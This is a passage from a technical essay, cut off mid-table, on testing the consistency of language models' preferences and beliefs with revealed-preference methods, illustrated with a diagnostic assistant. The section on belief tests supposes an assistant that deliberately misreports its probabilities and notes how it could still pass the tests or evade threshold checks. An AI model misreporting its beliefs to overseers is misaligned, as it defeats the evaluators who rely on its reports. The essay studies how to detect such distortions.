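Besides random choice, an evaluator has to rule out a fixed rule that ignores prices. A model that puts 50 points on each good every time has an index of exactly 1, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. It also passes the second check that Chen and colleagues used, which was whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, because 50 points buy fewer units of a more expensive good. GPT-3.5 seems to have done more than follow such a rule, since its estimated preferences imply that it moved points towards the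 cheaper good, but an evaluator couldn't have learned this from the index alone.

Later models have done about as well. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and stranger tasks with four of them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average indices between 0.994 and 1.000, while two much smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, were between 0.953 and 0.994. In these experiments, each model could see its earlier choices when it made the next one, which may explain some of the consistency. The scores are therefore weaker evidence that a model would choose consistently for 25 different users.

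Scores from different experiments are hard to compare, because an experiment with more budgets offers more chances for a contradiction. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) describes an experiment with 50 budgets in which only 20 of 154 people obeyed GARP throughout and the average index was 0.870.

Andrews suggests that random choices may be less likely to pass the test in settings richer than two goods and a few budgets. Adding budgets probably does have this effect, but adding goods makes random choices more likely to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share of random choices that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In their simulations with realistic grocery prices, over 90% of random choosers passed with 10 budgets and nine goods. With 20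 budgets, 13 goods were enough to reach that rate.

A test that asks a model to fill a realistic shopping basket may look demanding but be nearly impossible to fail. Choices can contradict each other only if at least one basket favours goods that are cheap at some other set of prices. Someone who spreads money at random over many goods rarely favours any group of them strongly.

Stronger assumptions can restore some of the test's power. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, practically every random chooser passed. When Crawford and Tian also required consistent choices within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7% did. But a model that fails this version may still have perfectly consistent preferences, because its preferences within one group may depend on what it chooses from the others.

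Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' moral choices were more consistent than random ones. He asked 39 models to rate how far they agreed with five moral claims, for example that it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, he restricted the possible combinations of ratings, much as a budget restricts purchases, and offered 100 of the allowed combinations. A model passed at the 5% level if its choices were more consistent than 95% of random choices from the same lists. Seven models passed, and about two would be expected to pass by luck, so this is some evidence of stable moral preferences in a few models but little evidence of them in the rest.

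### Wording and role

Small changes in presentation lowered the model's consistency more than randomness in its output did in these experiments. When Chen and colleagues changed the price format from "1 point buys X units" to "1 unit costs Y points", GPT-3.5's index fell from nearly 1 to about 0.9 in three of the tasks and to 0.698 in the task about sharing with a stranger. In that task, it now tended to give relatively more to whichever person was more expensive to pay. Offering 11 ready-made allocations instead of a free choice lowered the index to between 0.780 and 0.908. People were also affected, but less. Since the budgets themselves hadn't changed, the high original scores depended partly on how the prices were stated.

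Andrews would count contradictions between two wordings of the same problem against the model. This seems right if the evaluator wants to know how the model will behave with real users, who won't all use the same wording. It is less clearly right if one wording makes the model misjudge what it can afford, since the resulting choices are then weak evidence of its preferences.

An assistant can reasonably want different things in different roles, so an evaluator who pooled answers from several roles could find contradictions that don't appear within any single role. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within it. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that assigned occupations and other personal details changed the models' preferences in economic games but didn't make their budget choices less consistent. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in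 which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

### The axioms of expected utility

A model that maximises some utility function over shopping baskets might still handle probabilities badly. The standard theorem about choices between lotteries, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses four axioms. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two options. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. *Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* means that mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

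Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a test for each. To test completeness, they asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options the second time, and failed the model if its choice changed. To test continuity, they had the model choose between a sure $20 and a lottery paying either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the sure $20 to the lottery once and not switch back. Across model families, models that reasoned in writing before answering passed the tests more often than models that answered straight away.

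Reasoning may not have given these models more stable preferences of their own. The prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so they tested whether it could pursue a goal it had been given. Reasoning should help with that because it gives the model room to do the arithmetic. Where the prompts set no goal, reasoning models tended to maximise expected money anyway. They may really be risk-neutral, or they may have treated the questions as a maths exercise. In one published transcript, a model choosing between $20 and $30 wrote that as an AI it couldn't receive money, concluded that it should say "Indifferent", and then chose the $30.

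*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models without any reasoning. Each model read the expected return and risk of each investment option, then picked one by producing a single token, the unit of text that language models generate. All 12 got the maximum score for choosing an investment that had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000, so circular preferences were rare even without reasoning.

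That fits poorly with the conclusion of Tak and colleagues that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies treated the order of the options. Most of Buchanan and Foster's models strongly favoured one position when the two investments were identical, but the transitivity score averages over both orders, which cancels out this bias. Tak and colleagues counted it as a violation when a model changed its answer after the options were swapped. Both methods are defensible, because averaging shows whether there is a consistent preference beneath the bias, while counting changed answers shows what a user who asks once will get.

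Buchanan and Foster found a more serious problem when they added a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two. Adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, but for many models it did. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means no effect. The softmax rule requires these odds to stay the same, because it makes the odds between two actions depend only on their own expected costs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't include this requirement. A model that fails it may therefore rank options consistently but not choose between them as the softmax formula predicts.

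### Is breaking an axiom a mistake?

The case is strongest for probabilities, and it doesn't depend on anyone betting against the model. The forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain can be scored by their squared errors. If it rains, the errors are 0.4 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.41. Coherent forecasts of 0.55 and 0.45 would have totaled 0.405. If it stays dry, the totals are 0.61 and 0.605. The coherent forecasts have the lower total error either way, so the model could have known that its own were worse without knowing whether it would rain.

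The usual argument against circular preferences is the money pump, in which an agent with such preferences pays to trade A for B, B for C and C for A. The argument assumes that the agent considers each trade separately. An agent that knows the whole sequence can see that accepting C will lead it to pay for A. It prefers B to A, so it stops at B after one payment. Defenders of the axioms have responded with more elaborate sequences in which even an agent that plans ahead pays for something it could have kept for free.

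Some writers on AI risk have made the stronger claim that theorems prove any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own lights than another it could have followed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. The theorems people cite mostly show that if an agent's preferences meet the axioms, a utility function can represent them. Showing that an agent will lose something by breaking an axiom takes a separate argument, which Thornley thinks fails for the completeness axiom.

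Suppose an assistant helps choose between surgery, which offers a longer life, and medication, which offers a more comfortable one. It has no preference between the two, but it prefers surgery alone to surgery with a pointless extra blood test. If it valued surgery and medication equally, it would prefer medication to surgery with the blood test, but it has no preference between those either. So it might swap surgery for medication, then medication for surgery with the blood test, and end up with an option it considers worse than the one it started with.

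Thornley answers that the assistant can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up plain surgery, it refuses surgery with the blood test. It avoids the loss without deciding how much comfort a year of life is worth.

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent would still have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose it has two aims and refuses any trade that harms either. A coin toss decides which of two trades it will be offered. One gains 3 points on the first aim and loses 1 on the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent would refuse both, but if it committed before the toss to accepting whichever trade came up, it would gain an average of 1 point on each aim. Enough commitments of this kind would give it something like a fixed exchange rate between the aims. This shows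 that incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off if it can foresee its choices and bind itself, but not that every agent with such preferences is making a mistake.

Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and a language model usually can't do that across separate conversations. An assistant with reasonable but incomplete preferences could therefore suffer the loss that the rule prevents. Forced choices can also make its preferences look intransitive. If the assistant has to pick one option every time, it may choose medication over surgery in one conversation and surgery with the blood test over medication in another. It also prefers surgery without the blood test to surgery with it, so its choices form a circle and it fails the test for transitivity. Letting the model answer "no preference" helps, as long as the evaluator doesn't count that answer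 as a failure. The completeness test of Tak and colleagues does count "incomparable" as a failure.

*Ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, is also hard to classify. Tak and colleagues offered models $30 for drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time. One model seemed neutral, but its choices followed the order of the options.

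Choosing the known urn does not by itself break any axiom of expected utility, because the model may suspect that the unknown urn has fewer red balls. The evaluator would have to ask again with black as the winning colour. If the model still strictly preferred the known urn, it would have to believe that the unknown urn had fewer than 25 red balls and fewer than 25 black ones.

Even that pattern can follow from a consistent rule. Suppose a model treats any share of red balls from 40% to 60% as possible, and values each bet by its worst case. A bet on either colour is then worth $12 with the unknown urn and $15 with the known one. A hospital might well want an assistant to reason in a similar way about a disease with no reliable statistics. But a model that judges every bet separately would sell a red ticket for $13 in one conversation and a black ticket for $13 in another, although the pair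 is certain to pay $30. An agent that considered both tickets together would refuse to sell them for $26.

Andrews accepts that some people may see ambiguity aversion as desirable, and points out that rules permitting it can also be tested on finite data. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues have used such tests on people's investment choices. These rules are more permissive than expected utility. Maximising expected utility is the special case of the worst-case rule in which the range contains only one probability, so any set of choices that passes the test for expected utility also passes the test for the worst-case rule, and some sets pass only the second. The hospital therefore also has to choose which rule to test before it sees the results.

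## Measuring the model's beliefs separately from its choices

Even when a model passes its consistency tests, many sets of costs can fit its choices, and which ones fit depends on what the model believed. Suppose the diagnostic assistant defers on a patient. If it assigns a 30% chance of illness, deferring is the best choice at the hospital's costs. If it assigns a 60% chance, answering "ill" would be better at those costs, so deferring makes sense only if the assistant assigns a lower cost to a doctor's time than the hospital does.

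An evaluator who is wrong about the assistant's beliefs will therefore credit it with preferences it doesn't have. Suppose an assistant weighs errors and deferrals exactly as the hospital does, but always reports half the probability it acts on. It starts deferring when it believes the chance of illness is 12.5%, but reports 6.25%. It starts saying "ill" at 50%, but reports 25%. An evaluator who trusts these reports when inferring the assistant's preferences from its choices will conclude that it considers a missed illness 12 times as bad as a false alarm, when it considers it four times as bad.

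### Two conversations per patient

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses patients whose true condition the evaluator knows but the model does not. Yamin and colleagues give the model a short description, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with an abnormal electrocardiogram, and ask for the probability that he has structural heart disease. In a new conversation, they give it the same description and ask whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They turn these answers into "ill", "not ill" or a deferral.

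They don't tell the model how bad each mistake is, and they assume nothing about what it values beyond the restriction that utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. They ask only whether its choices could come from a near-rational agent, which picks its actions with probabilities *q* that solve

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_a q_a\,\bigl[p\,u(a,1) + (1-p)\,u(a,0)\bigr] - C(q)$$

Here *p* is the agent's probability that the patient is ill, and *u*(*a*, 1) and *u*(*a*, 0) are the utilities of action *a* when the patient is ill and when they are not. The bracketed term is the action's expected utility. The penalty *C* depends only on the choice probabilities, and it allows the agent to sometimes take worse actions. One form of *C* gives the softmax rule.

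### Does the action carry extra information?

If the reported probability is the one that guides the model's choices, then an evaluator who knows it should learn nothing more about who is ill by also looking at the action. This condition is called *sufficiency*. Suppose the model reports 0.3 for each of 100 patients and then makes these decisions:

| Decision | Patients who are ill | Patients who are not ill | Share who are ill |
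|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| Anything else | 12 | 56 | 18% |

An agent that believed each of these patients had a 30% chance of being ill would expect the same utility from answering "ill" for each of them. It might answer "ill" some of the time, but equally often for the sick and the healthy. This model answered "ill" for 60% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones, so it must have used something in the descriptions that is not reflected in its reported probability.

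In symbols, θ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise, and sufficiency requires that for every action *a*

$$\Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

The model can pass even if the probability it reports is inaccurate. If 60 of the 100 patients had been ill, 0.3 would have been a poor estimate, but the model could still have passed by saying "ill" equally often in both groups. An unusual attitude to risk doesn't explain a failure either. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for agents that exaggerate small probabilities or mind losses more than they enjoy gains, as long as they apply these distortions to the belief alone.

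But a model can also fail because it reports its probabilities imprecisely. Suppose it acts on a probability of 0.4 for one patient and 0.2 for another, but reports 0.3 for both. It will say "ill" more often for the first patient, who is also more likely to be ill, so it will fail without hiding anything. A failure means that the reported number is an incomplete summary of what the model used, which may be due only to rounding.

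### Do choices follow the reported probability?

A model that reports and acts at random satisfies sufficiency, so Yamin and colleagues also require *monotonicity*, meaning that choices shift steadily in one direction as the reported probability rises. With only two actions, the share of patients the model calls "ill" should never fall as that probability rises. Allowing the model to defer complicates the requirement, because a sensible assistant defers rarely at 5%, often at 30% and rarely again at 90%.

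The solution is to give each action a weight equal to how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, *dₐ* = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0). At the hospital's costs, the weight is 1 for "ill", 0 for deferring and −4 for "not ill". The average weight of the model's choices should never fall as the reported probability rises:

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \ \le\ \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a \quad \text{whenever } p < p'$$

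The evaluator doesn't know the model's weights, so a computer searches for any that work. It sorts the cases into five groups by reported probability and calculates how often the model took each action in each group. It then looks for weights, scaled from 0 to 1, that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible, skipping neighbours with identical choices. If that smallest rise is positive, the model meets the condition strictly. If it is negative, no weights work.

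For example, suppose a model that never defers says "ill" for 20%, 50% and 40% of patients in three successive groups. If "ill" has a weight of 1 and "not ill" a weight of 0, the weighted sum rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.1. If the weights are swapped, it falls by 0.3 between the first two groups. The best achievable margin is −0.1, so the model fails.

Since the computer may choose any weights, an assistant can pass even if it says "ill" more often when illness is *less* likely. Its choices do follow from its reported beliefs, but they favor the wrong diagnosis.

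### What passing both tests establishes

Yamin and colleagues prove that a near-rational agent that believes the reported probabilities could have produced the data only if both conditions hold. They also prove the converse, after slightly loosening the technical conditions on the penalty, by constructing such an agent. It takes each action as often as the model did at each reported probability. Sufficiency ensures that the agent's actions are related to the patients' true conditions in the same way as the model's, and monotonicity ensures that some utility function and penalty make those action frequencies optimal.

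An evaluator who has only this kind of data and assumes nothing about what the model values therefore can't devise a stricter test. But passing doesn't prove that the model holds the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass.

Even the assistant that simply halves its probabilities passes both tests, because anyone who knows the reported number can double it to get the real one, and the assistant's choices rise with either number. The tests can detect missing information and erratic use of the reported number, but not a distortion that keeps every patient in the right order. Such a distortion can still turn a cost of 4 into a cost of 12.

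### Results on four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant colic. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the others came from probability networks built by a pediatrician. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

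Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairings of model and task. To see how much the reported probabilities left out, the researchers trained one formula to predict illness from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. Adding the action reduced squared error on new cases by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. On diabetes, the action improved predictions by about 30% for Llama and by less than 1% for each of the other models. On heart disease, it improved them by 22% for DeepSeek-R1, whose overall average was only 5%. A reported probability that works well for one diagnosis may therefore leave out a lot of information for another. Correcting the reported probabilities to match how often patients were ill didn't make them sufficient, because rescaling a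 number can't add missing information.

The models did better on monotonicity, meeting it strictly in 9 of the 16 pairings. Only one pairing, Llama on fever, clearly violated it. In the other six, the data didn't rule out a margin of zero. So the reported probabilities mostly moved with the choices, though they didn't capture everything behind them.

Llama's reported probabilities also depended on how the researchers asked. When the prompt added that they would score the estimate by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reporting, Llama's answers typically moved by about 0.22, compared with about 0.10 between repetitions of the same prompt. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the change was no larger than the variation between repetitions. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily report probabilities that were coherent with one another.

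### Many imperfect measurements of one belief

If a single answer measures a belief imprecisely, an evaluator can ask several questions and combine the answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required decisions.

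They assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, *z*, and that it affects every decision *j* through a simple formula:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{\Pr(a_j = 0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

As the belief rises, the model becomes steadily more likely to answer yes, and β controls how sharply it switches. The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of answers in one number. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred the belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

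For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A single reported probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers combined. In the best models, it alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing, but it was a much poorer substitute in weak models. Adding a second hidden quantity didn't improve the predictions.

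Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test with the inferred belief in place of the reported one. For capable models, the average violation was below 5% of the rate at which the outcome occurred. This is encouraging, but the inferred belief was based on all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which makes some of the agreement automatic.

For twelve of the decisions, the prompt fixed the threshold. It might say to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease is at least 20%, or say that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. All three imply a threshold of 20%. An assistant that halves its reported probabilities but follows the first instruction faithfully would appear to start screening at 10%, so known thresholds can expose a distortion that the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity miss. An assistant that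 lies deliberately could still avoid detection by acting on its false probability whenever the prompt states a threshold.

GPT-5.6 Terra's apparent thresholds were close to the instructed ones. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. They could have misunderstood the odds or had a real aversion to betting.

The study also indicates how much noise separate conversations can add. The researchers had two of the models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them.

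One remedy is to let the model reason once, copy that reasoning into two conversations, and ask for the probability in one and the decision in the other. In these experiments, answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better. But if the shared reasoning already contains a number or a verdict, it will create the agreement that the evaluator wants to test. Smolin and Wilder avoided asking for a number during the reasoning stage for a similar reason.

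### Does reported confidence guide decisions?

A model can also have beliefs about its own answers, and act on them by answering or abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions before giving them the option to abstain. They used both the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer and a confidence rating it gave in a separate step. When they later allowed abstention, each measure helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after they accounted for the other measure. This was true of all four models. GPT-4o's choices implied that it became more likely to answer than abstain when it assigned its chosen answer a probability above about 77%.

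To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction that separated high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7% at the high-confidence extreme. But they had picked the contrasting questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

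A model's confidence rating could predict its decisions well without being a good estimate of whether its answers are correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide later whether to show the answer to a user. In four models that answered without reasoning first, ratings in words distinguished kept answers from withdrawn ones better than right answers from wrong ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points in the share of pairs ranked correctly. When Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the answer's own probability under the model could explain, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness.

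The assistant would pass both belief tests even if its reported "probability of illness" really measured how inclined it is to say "ill". It would say "ill" more often as that number rose, and its decisions would contain no information about the patient beyond the number. The evaluator would then mistake this inclination for a belief that explains the decision.

If a model's stated confidence is a belief, the model should also respond to the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly ever abstained at any level. On very difficult questions with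 penalties of 10 or more, the ten models made the choice implied by their own stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence, and every model's score on those questions improved. All ten scores were still below zero, so abstaining every time would have been better. The models were overconfident as well as unresponsive to the penalty, and correcting the decisions fixed only the unresponsiveness.

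These results seem to conflict with the finding that strong models follow instructed thresholds, but the tasks differ. It may be harder for a model to withhold its own answer than to recommend against screening someone, especially since training often rewards models for answering. The wording of the prompt also matters. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a given confidence, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3. They tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma 3 abstain every time at the highest threshold. An evaluator who tries only one prompt could easily conclude that a model ignores its confidence.

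In the contract experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the models made roughly rational decisions. This is weak evidence that stated confidence guides choices, because the researchers kept the stakes at $1 either way and estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained experience, it came to accept only about half the contracts, while its stated chances of success fell much less. The researchers interpreted this as strong risk aversion. But the same pattern would appear if the probability guiding its decisions had fallen further than the one it reported, in which case an error in measuring the model's beliefs would have been mistaken for a preference.

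Bets offer another check, because a model that gives an event a higher probability than the market does should bet on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for probabilities on open forecasting questions, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. In every setting, at most 79% of each model's bets were on the side its stated probability favoured. Seeing the market's estimate might reasonably make a model bet less, but it shouldn't usually make it switch sides. The models chose the same side under two different payoff rules about 85% to 90% of the time, so something consistent other than their reported probabilities seems to have guided their bets.

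### Stated reasons

An evaluator might also ask the model why it made a decision. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers estimated each attribute's weight from one set of choices and used the weights to predict new ones. The predictions were right about 80% of the time, but the attribute the model named had the largest estimated influence in only 61% of cases.

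Some of these mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had similar influence. In a related comparison, the model named a different attribute in 42% of such cases, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated. The researchers also took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one they had inferred from its past choices, and removed each in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the decision 59% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36% of the time. So if the assistant attributes a deferral to the patient's age, the evaluator should remove the age from the record and see whether the assistant still defers.

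## Estimating the model's preferences and scoring its decisions

Reported probabilities are imperfect measurements of what guides a model's decisions, but an evaluator can still use them to infer how bad the model would have to consider each kind of mistake for its decisions to make sense. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues do this with the same four diagnostic tasks and four models as in their belief tests. They collect probabilities and decisions in separate conversations and estimate how bad each model seems to consider each kind of mistake. They then count how often the model's decisions are the best ones given those estimates.

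### From decisions to costs

Suppose the evaluator has two guesses about the diagnostic assistant's penalties and three recorded decisions to compare them on. Both guesses use a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, a penalty of 0.5 for a deferral and a noise level of 0.1. The penalty for a missed illness is 4 in one guess and 1 in the other. The softmax rule gives the probability of each decision under each guess.

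| Reported chance of illness | Decision | Probability if a missed illness costs 4 | Probability if a missed illness costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | "Not ill" | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 30% | Defer | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 70% | "Ill" | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All three | | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The record is more than seven times as probable if a missed illness has a weight of 4 than if the two mistakes are equally bad. Nearly all of the difference comes from the patient with a 30% chance of being ill, because an assistant that treated the mistakes as equally bad would usually have called that patient "not ill".

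*Maximum likelihood* estimation extends this comparison to every possible set of costs. A computer searches for the costs *c* that make the recorded decisions most probable:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \sum_i \log \Pr(a_i \mid p_i;\, c)$$

Here *aᵢ* is the decision for patient *i* and *pᵢ* is the reported probability of illness. Adding logarithms gives the same estimated costs as multiplying the probabilities, and it avoids products too small for a computer to store accurately.

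The search can recover only the ratios between costs, because the softmax rule divides each expected cost by the noise. Costs of 1, 4 and 0.5 with noise of 0.1 predict exactly the same behaviour as costs of 10, 40 and 5 with noise of 1, so data on the model's decisions can't distinguish them. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix the noise at 1 and report the costs of a missed illness and of a deferral, each relative to the cost of a false alarm. In the example, these ratios are 4 and 0.5 either way. With the noise fixed, the overall size of the fitted costs shows how strictly the model follows them, with larger costs indicating stricter adherence.

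The formula also assumes that deferring carries the same penalty whether or not the patient is ill. A model might reasonably weigh a delay more heavily for sick patients, since it can be dangerous for them and merely annoying for others. Such a model would defer less often when illness is probable, and because the formula can't attribute this to a varying penalty for deferral, its estimates of the other penalties would be slightly wrong.

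### The consistency score

Once the evaluator has fitted costs, each patient has a best action, the one with the lowest expected cost at the reported probability. The consistency score of Yamin and colleagues is the percentage of decisions that match it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1\bigl[a_i = a^{*}(p_i, \hat{c})\bigr]$$

They also asked the models directly how heavily to penalize a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral relative to one another, once in general and once for each patient, and scored the same decisions against those answers. In another condition, they included the model's own reported probability in the decision prompt and fitted new penalties to the resulting decisions.

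| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models describe their own objectives poorly. That may be right, but the comparison favours the fitted costs, because they were chosen to match the decisions, whereas the models named theirs without seeing the decisions. The models were also asked what the costs "should be" in a decision support system. A model could recommend counting a missed illness as ten times worse than a false alarm without claiming that it decides that way itself.

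Even with this advantage, the fitted costs matched fewer decisions than the general self-reported costs in three of the 16 pairings of model and task. For Llama on infant colic, the fitted costs matched 60% and the self-reported costs matched 66%. This can happen because maximum likelihood doesn't maximise the number of matches. It heavily penalises costs that make a decision look nearly impossible, so the fit can lose several narrow matches in order to avoid one large miss.

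Agreement jumps to between 85% and 100% when the prompt includes the model's own probability, and there are two possible explanations. The models may weigh mistakes consistently in both conditions, and look inconsistent in the baseline only because the probability they report is a noisy measure of the one they use. Or they may apply a cut-off to whatever number the prompt contains. In that case, much of the agreement arises because the evaluator calculates the best action from the same number the model was given.

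Another condition makes the second explanation more plausible. When the prompt gave the frequency of illness among similar patients instead of the model's own estimate, the scores were about as high, between 90% and 99%. The models seem to follow a number regardless of where it came from. An evaluator could check this by supplying a random number. If the decisions fit it just as well, the high score is weak evidence of how the model decides when it has only a patient's record.

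The fitted costs changed too. With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, so their decisions implied a higher cost of deferral. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to stating the uncertainty explicitly. Part of the shift may also come from the sample answer in the prompt, since language models often imitate the examples they get. The sample answer reads "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts with a probability.

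### High scores from constant deferral

If an assistant defers on every patient, a deferral cost of zero fits its decisions perfectly, but a higher cost can too. With costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.05 for a deferral, deferring is the best action whenever the probability of illness is between 0.0125 and 0.95. Under these costs, the assistant scores 100% unless the test set includes patients outside that range.

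The same is true of any action the assistant favours. Some set of costs makes "ill" the best answer for every patient, and another makes "not ill" the best. An assistant that takes the same action for 90% of its patients will therefore score at least 90% under some set of costs, even if its decisions are unrelated to the probabilities it reports.

This seems to have happened in the experiments. Yamin and colleagues note that some models almost always deferred under the baseline prompt, but don't give the share for each task. On diabetes, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs in 98.6% of cases and its self-reported costs in none. Most likely, it deferred on almost every patient, while its self-reported costs never favoured deferral. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the share matching its fitted costs fell to 72%. It probably became less consistent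 by this measure because it started to distinguish between patients.

The monotonicity test of Yamin and colleagues supports this reading, because this model's margin on diabetes was zero. So in the pairing with the highest consistency score, the model's choices did not respond steadily to its stated beliefs.

Constant deferral also makes the fitted costs nearly meaningless. Raising the costs of both kinds of mistake relative to deferral always makes the recorded decisions more probable, so the search has no natural stopping point. The evaluator learns that the assistant would rather defer than risk either mistake, but almost nothing about which mistake it considers worse.

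### Held-out patients and a constant rule

The score would be more informative if the evaluator fitted the costs on some patients, scored the assistant on others, and compared the result with that of a rule that always picks the assistant's most common action. Ten invented patients can illustrate this. With so few, the evaluator can skip maximum likelihood and look for costs that match as many decisions as possible in the first five cases. Costs of 1 for a false alarm, 3 for a missed illness and 0.3 for a deferral match all five. The best policy at these costs is to say "not ill" when the probability of illness is below 10%, defer between 10% and 70%, and say "ill" above 70%.

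| Patient | Use | Reported chance of illness | Decision | Best action at the fitted costs | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitting | 3% | "Not ill" | "Not ill" | Yes |
| 2 | Fitting | 15% | Defer | Defer | Yes |
| 3 | Fitting | 40% | Defer | Defer | Yes |
| 4 | Fitting | 60% | Defer | Defer | Yes |
| 5 | Fitting | 85% | "Ill" | "Ill" | Yes |
| 6 | Held out | 5% | Defer | "Not ill" | No |
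| 7 | Held out | 8% | "Not ill" | "Not ill" | Yes |
| 8 | Held out | 25% | Defer | Defer | Yes |
| 9 | Held out | 50% | Defer | Defer | Yes |
| 10 | Held out | 90% | Defer | "Ill" | No |

The commonest action among the fitting patients is deferral, so the constant rule is to defer every time.

| | Fitting patients | Held-out patients | All ten, fitted and scored together |
|---|---|---|---|
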